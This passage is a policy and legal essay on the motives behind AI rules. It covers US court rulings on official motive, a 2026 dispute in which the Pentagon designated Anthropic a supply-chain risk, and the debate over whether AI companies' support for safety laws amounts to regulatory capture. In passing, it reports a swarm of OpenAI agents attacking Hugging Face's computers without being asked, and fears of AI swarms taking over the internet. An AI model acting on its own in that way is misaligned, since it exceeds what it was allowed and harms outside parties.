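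The motives in these games can also differ from a politician's. The investor in Bonn and the self-serving Player A gained only if the other player complied. A senator who wants votes can benefit as soon as her bill passes, whether or not anyone obeys it. A developer that breaks the law mainly endangers the public, so defiance would be a poor way to punish the senator. The games fit better where a company's compliance helps a rival that lobbied for the rule or enriches the rule-maker, as when a government demands a share of the company's sales.

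The evidence on public support is easier to apply to AI policy, because the participants were ordinary people judging others' motives, much as voters do, but none of these experiments used an AI rule. A direct test would show people the same audit bill and vary only what they are told about its backer. For instance, one version could name no backer, another could name a large AI developer, and a third could name the developer and remind people that it could have opposed the bill. Researchers would need about 1,500 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%.

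Researchers would also need to find out why support fell. Voters may take a developer's backing as a clue that the bill is weak, or they may believe the bill works but dislike helping a company that gains from it. Researchers could tell half the participants that independent experts had found the bill effective. If the developer's backing then made little difference to that group's support, people had been using it as evidence about the bill. If it still lowered their support, they were objecting to the motive itself.

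Studying compliance would require field data. If two states passed nearly identical audit laws, and one let its agency keep the fines while the other sent them to the treasury, researchers could compare how many near misses the same developers voluntarily reported to each state.

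## Court rulings that turn on an official's motive

A company that resents a rule-maker's motive can refuse to cooperate, and in the United States it can also sue. A judge who finds a forbidden motive can strike down the rule, but judges rarely do. They usually ask whether the government had the power to make the rule and whether its text or effect violates someone's rights. But some constitutional rights protect people against being treated badly for particular reasons, such as their race or their criticism of the government, so judges in those cases must decide why an official acted.

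### Why judges usually ignore motive

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. Congress had made it a crime to destroy a draft card the year before, and O'Brien argued that it had done so to silence protesters. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It found that the law helped the draft run smoothly, and it refused to strike down an otherwise constitutional law because of an alleged bad motive. The Court reasoned that one legislator's speech doesn't reveal why scores of others voted for a law, and that Congress could pass the same law again after a legislator made a "wiser" speech about it.

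The audit bill shows how hard it is to find a legislature's motive. Suppose the bill needs 51 votes and gets 60. Twenty legislators fear pandemics, 20 want to please voters, 15 want to please the large developer and 5 have traded their votes for something else. The bill would fail if it lost any one of the first three groups, so all three motives are necessary, but no majority of legislators shares any one of them.

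In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Jackson, Mississippi, keep its public swimming pools closed. The city had closed them after a court ruled that it could not segregate them. Black residents said the city wanted to avoid integration, while the city said it could not run integrated pools safely and economically. In the Court's opinion, Justice Hugo Black repeated that motives are hard to establish. He added that striking down a law because of its supporters' motives would be futile, because the city could pass it again for different reasons.

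That objection has some force, since a legislature can pass the same law again with a cleaner record, and the law will have the same effects. But passing it again takes votes and time, and some supporters may have left office or may not want to defend it on other grounds. The objection also depends on the view that courts should care only about a law's effects. If closing pools because Black people would swim in them is itself wrong, residents have a complaint even if a city with a real budget problem could have closed the same pools.

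### How a challenger proves a motive

The Supreme Court soon gave motive a larger role. In 1976 it held that a law that treats races alike on its face does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection merely because it harms one race more than another. The challenger must also prove a discriminatory purpose, so the court has to examine why officials adopted the law.

*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) explained how to prove one. A developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Court said that race need not be the only motive or even the main one, as long as it was a motivating factor. It listed several kinds of evidence:

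- whether the decision falls more heavily on one group
- the history behind it and the events that led up to it
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the considerations that usually decide such cases
- what the decision-makers said at the time, including in minutes and reports

The developer lost, partly because the village had zoned the land for single-family houses long before and had followed its usual procedure.

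A challenger who proves a forbidden motive can still lose if the government then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. The Court applied the same approach to a teacher's free-speech claim on the same day. Suppose an AI agency fines a developer for a late safety report shortly after the developer criticised the governor. If the developer shows that its criticism was a motivating factor, the agency could defend the fine by showing that it fined companies that had not criticised the governor the same amount for equally late reports.

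This defence partly answers the futility objection. If the government would have made the same decision without the motive, the court leaves that decision in place, so a ruling against a motive should overturn only decisions that depended on it.

### A reason that was not the real one

Federal agencies are easier to challenge than legislatures because they generally have to give reasons for what they do. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Records showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it before the Justice Department did.

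In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could lawfully have added a citizenship question to the 2020 census on the evidence before him. But it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because his stated reason seemed "contrived". The majority did not have to decide what his real reason was. It also said that a court may not reject an agency's stated reason simply because political considerations or other unstated reasons influenced the official. An agency head who wants votes can therefore defend an AI rule in court if her stated safety reason is also genuine.

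The administration could have tried again with an honest explanation, but it had to print the forms, and it dropped the question within weeks. The ruling kept the question off that census, even though the same question might have been legal with a better record.

### Protecting an industry from competition

People often suspect that AI rules are motivated by profit. Federal appeals courts uphold an ordinary economic law if it could rationally serve a legitimate purpose, even one the legislators never thought of. But they disagree about whether one such motive, shielding an industry from competition, counts as a legitimate purpose when the law serves no other.

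The leading cases concern coffins. Several states let only licensed funeral directors sell them, although a shop that sells coffins doesn't handle bodies.

| Case | State | Result | View of protecting an industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Craigmiles v. Giles* (Sixth Circuit, 2002) | Tennessee | Struck down | Not a legitimate purpose by itself |
| *Powers v. Harris* (Tenth Circuit, 2004) | Oklahoma | Upheld | Legitimate unless it violates a specific constitutional provision or federal law |
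| *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (Fifth Circuit, 2013) | Louisiana | Struck down | Not a legitimate purpose by itself |

Monks who made wooden coffins brought the Louisiana case. The state argued that its law protected consumers and public health, but the state didn't require a coffin for burial or regulate how coffins were made, so the judges found no rational link between the law and those goals. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the disagreement unresolved.

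None of these courts would strike down the audit bill just because a large developer wrote it to burden a rival, since outside tests could plausibly prevent harm. The split would matter if a law let only one company's software perform the tests and had no plausible safety reason for the restriction. That law would be more likely to be struck down in Texas (Fifth Circuit) than in Colorado (Tenth Circuit).

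### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The main AI case on motive began as a contract dispute. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while those limits were in force.

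In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and the sides exchanged draft language for months. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

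Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal paperwork followed on March 3.

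Hegseth used two statutes that give the risk similar names but define it differently. Section 3252 of title 10 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while section 4713 of title 41 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Congress assigned challenges under section 4713 directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so Anthropic sued there and in California on the same day.

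### The government's reasons and the company's evidence

In the California case, the government's rationale came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Department would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law, sought an approval role in operations, questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

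Anthropic answered the technical claims with sworn statements that the government did not rebut. Once the Department installs a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The Department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. Amodei had also told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned.

Most of Anthropic's evidence on motive concerned timing and inconsistency. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before calling Anthropic a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on a new model, Mythos.

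### Retaliation in California

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She applied the approach the Supreme Court had developed in the 1970s and found that Anthropic had spoken on a public issue, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motivating factor in the penalties. For the finding on motive, she relied on the two social media posts, their timing and Michael's complaints about the press.

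The government then argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin answered that the government had to show what it *would* have done, not just what it could have done. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in records from before the dispute became public. In another filing, the government had said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company the penalties, which made it harder to blame them on its refusal.

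The breadth of the penalties also counted against the government. Distrust of Claude in weapons systems doesn't explain why a defence contractor couldn't use it for unrelated work, or why agencies with no security role had to stop using it. Lin contrasted the case with a 2026 appeals ruling on another of the president's orders. Hostile remarks in the talking points accompanying that order did not void it, because it had a legitimate security basis and the government would have issued it anyway.

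Besides the motive, she found that the designation did not fit section 3252, that it was arbitrary, and that Anthropic had no fair chance to respond first. The designation would therefore have failed even if she had never considered why Hegseth made it. The ruling also left the Department free to choose another supplier instead of Anthropic.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the case, objected that Lin had underrated the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the Department must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on.

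### No retaliation in Washington

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

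On retaliation, the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered a serious penalty, but found no causal link between the two. Its argument, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that the Department had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas thought that angry official rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an action is lawful, and noted that Hegseth's post was also about the contract.

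Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she had no need to decide the speech question.

Anthropic argued that a company can't be a supply-chain risk under section 4713 unless it means harm. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority disagreed because "manipulate" need not imply bad intent and the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product rather than why. The law can therefore cover a developer that limits its model for safety reasons as well as one that intends sabotage.

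### Why the courts disagreed

Lin reviewed the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business, and a formal designation, while the appeals court reviewed the narrower exclusion under section 4713. A contract dispute is a more plausible reason for a narrow exclusion than for a boycott. But the two courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from largely the same events.

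| Period | Anthropic's position on the contract | Anthropic's public statements | The Department's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to summer 2025 | Restrictions in force, with no demand to remove them | General advocacy of AI safety | Security clearance and a new agreement |
| December 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Refused to drop two restrictions | General advocacy of AI safety | Negotiation |
| Mid-January to February 24 | Still refused | Amodei's essay, an interview with him and press reports of the dispute | Negotiation, then an ultimatum |
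| February 26 to March 3 | Final refusal | Published the refusal | Ban and designation |

The appeals court emphasised that Anthropic had gone unpunished through years of public speech, while Lin emphasised that the same was true during months of privately refusing the terms. Neither observation settles whether Anthropic was punished for its speech or for its refusal, because its final refusal was itself a public statement. The clearest evidence would come from a company that gave an equally final refusal in private, but there wasn't one.

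On the available evidence, Lin has the better argument about the wider penalties, which went far beyond what a lack of trust in one product would require. The narrower exclusion is harder to judge, because the Department had an ordinary reason to stop relying on a supplier that refused its terms. Still, the appeals court's finding of no causal link seems too strong if the Department relied on the same risk analysis for both designations, since Michael had listed the company's conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown. A finding that the Department would have excluded Claude anyway would have been easier to defend.

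*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warned that under the appeals ruling, criticising the government might be enough to get a company designated a supply-chain risk. That goes further than the ruling, in which the court accepted that such criticism is protected. The more immediate danger is that officials who punish a critic during contract talks can now cite the contract as their reason.

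### Where the case stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm said such requests usually fail, but thought this one had a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

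At the start of December 2026, one designation of Anthropic was void and the other was in force. The California court had made its injunction permanent, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in that court as of October. Under the surviving designation, the Department can still require contractors to report or remove Anthropic's products in work for the military, so Anthropic's victory on motive in California has not restored its position as a supplier.

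### Which motives count

Judges who examine the motive behind a rule look for a reason that the Constitution or a statute forbids, so showing that the rule's backers were selfish is usually not enough. Wanting votes is not a forbidden reason, and wanting profit is one only in some circuits, when a law does nothing but protect an industry.

| Suspected motive | Usual result if the challenger proves it |
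|---|---|
| Winning votes | The rule stands |
| Helping an industry | The rule stands if it could serve another legitimate purpose; otherwise circuits disagree |
| Punishing speech, or harming people because of their race | The action falls unless the government shows it would have acted the same way anyway |
| A hidden reason behind an agency's false one | The agency has to decide again and explain itself honestly |

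Lawyers also disagree about how much of an order courts should strike down when its motive was forbidden. In a separate appeal over several executive orders, the Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, argued that retaliation had motivated every part of them and that courts should strike down the orders entirely. If courts agree, they could void a sensible provision along with the punitive ones.

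A developer that challenged the audit law on the grounds that its rival had lobbied for it, or that the senator wanted to be governor, would almost certainly lose. It would have a much better case if an official used the law to punish it for criticising her. This is one way an official's discretion lets her motive change a rule's effect without any change to its text. Proving retaliation would often depend on the official carelessly revealing her reasons. In California, the best evidence came from posts that the president and Hegseth published themselves.

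## AI safety laws backed by AI companies

While Anthropic and the government argued in court about why officials had punished the company, its critics suspected that it wanted AI regulation in order to hold back competitors. Reading the laws Anthropic has supported is one way to check, because a law meant to shut out rivals should burden them more than it burdens the companies that asked for it.

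### The dispute of September 2026

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. AI systems had begun to speed up work on their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

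Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, employee-level access so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which might require the US government to waive antitrust law, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

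David Sacks, an investor who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied the next day in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had agreed with the essay, to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that their companies had a duopoly on the most capable models, so they needed neither anyone's permission nor a waiver to "form a cartel". He objected to replacing product liability with an approval process, and to letting evaluators with ties to Anthropic police its competitors. If the companies demanded their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down, he would consider it an attempt at regulatory capture.

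Sacks had made the charge before. In October 2025, he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

A company that thinks its unreleased models are dangerous can hold them back. But if it slows down alone, a less careful rival may overtake it, so a sincere company could still want a rule that binds everyone. Amodei gave this reason in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, writing that regulation also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily.

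The cartel charge is harder to dismiss, because a safety agreement and a cartel both limit competition. The risk depends largely on what the companies are allowed to discuss. They could still compete on price if they agreed only on how long to test a model before using it to build the next one. But if they also discussed release dates and customers, the agreement could raise prices without making anyone safer.

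### Grounds for suspicion

Critics pointed first to Anthropic's financial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It listed on the Nasdaq in November, after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Anthropic*, 2026). Regulation could help a company selling shares convince buyers that its lead will last, but investors don't usually welcome a promise to slow down. The offering therefore gave Anthropic a large stake in the outcome of AI regulation, but it didn't show which rules the company would prefer.

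A second ground was competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cited an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that these models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Open-weight models are also cheaper, and many are Chinese. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about open-weight models, and that developers of closed models stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, compared this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market.

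Two of the experts Tom's Hardware interviewed were suspicious of the companies but did not think they were insincere. Kristy Loke of King's College London called the timing of the request "very suspicious", but thought the companies had both safety and commercial worries. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought many of the safety views were genuine but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Open-weight models also pose a real safety problem, since users can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

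The third ground was the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative reported that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. It also reported that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If the reported sum is right, the contract seems the more serious conflict. An evaluator that receives $200 million a year from the company it evaluates has an obvious reason not to upset it, whereas METR's connection to Anthropic is through a donor. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluators and charging the developers for them.

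In a Townhall column, the commentator Erick Erickson repeated the fixed-cost objection to audits and added that Amodei had not mentioned product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. Erickson then disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column. Claude's authorship adds nothing to the evidence, since asking a model to compile public facts doesn't give it inside information about its maker's motives.

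Some of the critics have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, similarly argued in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* that audits and compulsory disclosures hurt small companies most, and that enforcing existing law against harmful uses of AI would often be better.

### How Amodei answered

Amodei had already replied to the charge of regulatory capture in August. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) quoted Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down leading developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic supported exempted companies that earned little revenue or spent little on training. Kahn thought Sacks had presented a false choice between regulation and competition. Large restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily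 than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
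- A government agency, or organisations it licenses, would test and audit models, and the agency could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every leading developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- Safety and security requirements would rise with a model's capability, and the agency could stop training or release if a developer didn't meet them.

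*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), from the Japanese news site Mynavi News, reported two more of Amodei's positions that bear on the capture charge. He wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, whereas a company seeking a weak national rule would be more likely to ask Congress to override the states. He also wanted to keep civil liability, so that a company that obeyed the AI rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. This answers the objection about liability, at least on paper.

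Anthropic also slowed its own AI development before any law required it to. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and it began a trial in which a new leading model would not help improve its successor for 14 days. But a social media user quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) suggested that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wanted the law to impose.

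Whether the waiting period would protect Anthropic depends on who else has to wait. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, and the rule delays each new model by two and a half months. If both companies wait, the gap stays at four months. If only the leader waits, it shrinks to a month and a half after one generation, and the follower is a month ahead after two. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could do other useful work while it waited.

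According to Mynavi News, Amodei's principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The leader's closest American rivals would have to wait too, so the rules would protect its position against them. Small companies far behind would be free to catch up, as would Chinese developers, who, as Hot Air pointed out, would not be bound by the law. The proposal could help Anthropic against Google but hurt it against a Chinese company, and it isn't obvious which effect would matter more to its profits.

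### What the enacted laws require

The laws already enacted are much milder than these proposals. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described as transparency bills. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had much of her state's bill rewritten to follow California's, so the two laws are similar.

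| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, with amendments agreed for 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Company support | Anthropic endorsed it in the last week before it passed | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the governor's version |
| Opposition | Technology trade groups; OpenAI urged the governor to rely on federal or European commitments instead | Technology trade groups and a political fund backed by AI investors |
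| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

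Neither law requires an outside audit or a licence, or sets a minimum level of safety for models. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise a developer that does not follow it. In California, a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither law protects a developer from an ordinary lawsuit by someone its model has harmed.

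These duties would do very little to drive out rivals. A developer that can afford to train such a model can afford to write a safety framework and a few reports. The exemption also removes most of the advantage that a fixed cost would give a large company. In California, a developer that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework.

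### How small is too small to cover?

Amodei said the revenue threshold in both laws protects small laboratories, according to Lawfare, but startups dispute that such laws spare them. Whether a law spares them depends on both its revenue threshold and its computing threshold. For a rough estimate, suppose a rented AI chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| Operations used in training | Approximate cost of the chips |
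|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million |
| 10^26 (California and New York) | $140 million |
| 10^27 | $1.4 billion |

At these prices, a startup could reach the first level after one good round of fundraising, but few companies could reach the second. Hot Air published a claim that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10^25, the figure the European Union uses, while today's leading models use about 10^27. If that is right, the draft would cover far more companies than the state laws do. It is unclear from the claim whether the draft also exempts companies with low revenue. If it exempts those with revenue below $500 million, a startup that spent $14 million on training would probably still be exempt. Without such an exemption, Amodei's claim to favour smaller competitors would be much less convincing.

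The effect on a startup also depends on what the rule requires. Having to publish a safety framework at a 10^25 threshold would be a nuisance, but needing a licence at the same threshold could put the startup out of business, because a company with six months of cash may not survive a four-month wait for approval. Sacks warned of such long waits when he called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the US state offices that issue driving licences.

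### How the bills changed before they passed

In 2024 the California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The original version would have created a new state agency and let the attorney general sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked for both provisions to be removed. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made many of the changes Anthropic requested, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

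SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. For part of 2025, the bill would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in September, the same month Anthropic endorsed the bill. Technology companies had fought compulsory audits elsewhere, but the timing doesn't show that Anthropic wanted this requirement removed. A year later, the company was asking for stronger audits.

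New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Clark criticised that version as too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies, though it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. In later negotiations, Hochul cut the maximum fines by 90% and dropped the ban.

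The lobbying record is much more consistent with companies wanting weaker rules than with companies wanting to exclude competitors. In all three bills, the changes reduced what the largest developers had to do. A company trying to burden small rivals would have had reason to keep the audits. But the changes also made the bills easier to pass, so a sincere supporter might have accepted them.

Anthropic's later behaviour counts against the view that it merely wanted weak rules. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. If Anthropic had backed SB 53 to head off stricter rules, it would be strange for it to ask for stricter rules nine months later.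 However, licensing is also the kind of rule that could most help a large developer at small rivals' expense, so the proposal makes it more plausible that Anthropic was seeking that advantage.

SB 53 also probably did not depend on Anthropic's support. The legislature had already passed a stronger bill over the objections of most large AI companies, so it would probably have passed SB 53 without Anthropic's endorsement. The endorsement may have mattered more to Newsom, because it let him sign a safety law that a leading developer said it could accept.

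### Private regulators and protection from lawsuits

Two other California bills dealt with a question that SB 53 left open, which is who should check the companies. SB 813, introduced in 2025, drew on an older idea called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark described it in a 2019 paper, when Clark worked at OpenAI, and again in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and can't keep up with its development. Their system would work as follows:

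1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private regulators design ways to achieve those results and apply for licences.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one.
4. The government checks whether the regulators' clients achieve the results, and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

Competition should push regulators to find cheaper and better methods. It could also push them to be lenient with their clients, so the system depends on the fourth step. The government could compare accident rates for common harms, such as bad medical advice. But if a catastrophe might happen only once in a century, a lenient regulator could have a perfect record for decades.

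In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House, proposed a voluntary system in which developers could be certified by a government-approved private body. Certification would protect them from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing the models. Ball worried that such lawsuits could stop AI development. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he pointed out that legislators had already restricted liability for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet platforms, and that software makers had largely avoided it.

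SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. In the original version, certification would have given developers a defence against some injury claims. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* cited the bill as a way for a state to encourage companies to meet safety standards. The bill did not pass in 2025.

Protection from lawsuits can favour large companies even though anyone may apply for it. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment, and certification would halve that chance at a cost of $2 million a year. A company that could pay the full judgment would save $10 million a year in expected damages. A startup with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it would save only $250,000 a year. The large company would buy the certificate and the startup would not, and customers might then treat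 the startup's lack of one as a warning. If the certifier is lenient, the large company also loses some of its financial incentive to be careful.

AB 1405 would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to register with a state agency and meet standards of independence. It would also have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The bill addresses the complaint about METR and Accenture more directly than SB 53 does, though it can't make an audit thorough.

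Amodei's November proposals keep part of Hadfield and Clark's design, since they would allow private organisations licensed by the government to do the testing. They do not include Ball's exchange, because Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply. Sacks's complaint that an approval process would replace product liability is therefore more accurate about SB 813 than about Amodei's plan or either of the enacted laws.

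### What experts expected capture to look like

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would leave AI unregulated or weakly regulated, or make the rules stress some goals at the expense of others. Sacks worries instead that the rules will be strict and keep competitors out.

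When describing how companies gain influence, 15 of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers discuss), 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and 9 mentioned control of information. These counts reflect the views of a small group in 2024, before any of these state laws existed, and don't measure how often capture happened.

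In the autumn of 2026, Amodei's essay set the agenda for politicians and journalists, who debated the pace of AI development and the use of embedded evaluators, both his terms. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, objected to this in an article quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. She urged policymakers to start from existing law, including product liability, instead of from technology executives' blog posts.

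Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) argues that AI safety rules carry an unusually high risk of capture, whether or not they are justified. He thinks most of the usual ways of preventing capture are especially hard to apply to AI. His argument gives a reason to design such rules carefully, but it doesn't show that any particular rule has been captured.

Regulating AI companies is difficult partly because officials need the companies' knowledge. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected opposing views on the industry's role. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, said that officials should collect information from AI companies but that the companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replied that governments often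 don't know what questions to ask, and that rules written without industry's knowledge could fail or do harm. These positions are closer than they look, because a legislator can require a developer to hand over its test results without letting it decide what counts as passing. She would still need a few experts of her own to interpret the results.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "tremendous self-policing". According to the Los Angeles Times, the accord urges companies to adopt internal controls that stop their products from hacking outside systems, and to set up a team that checks whether the products work as intended. It also urges them to hire independent auditors and give a committee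 of independent directors oversight of AI development.

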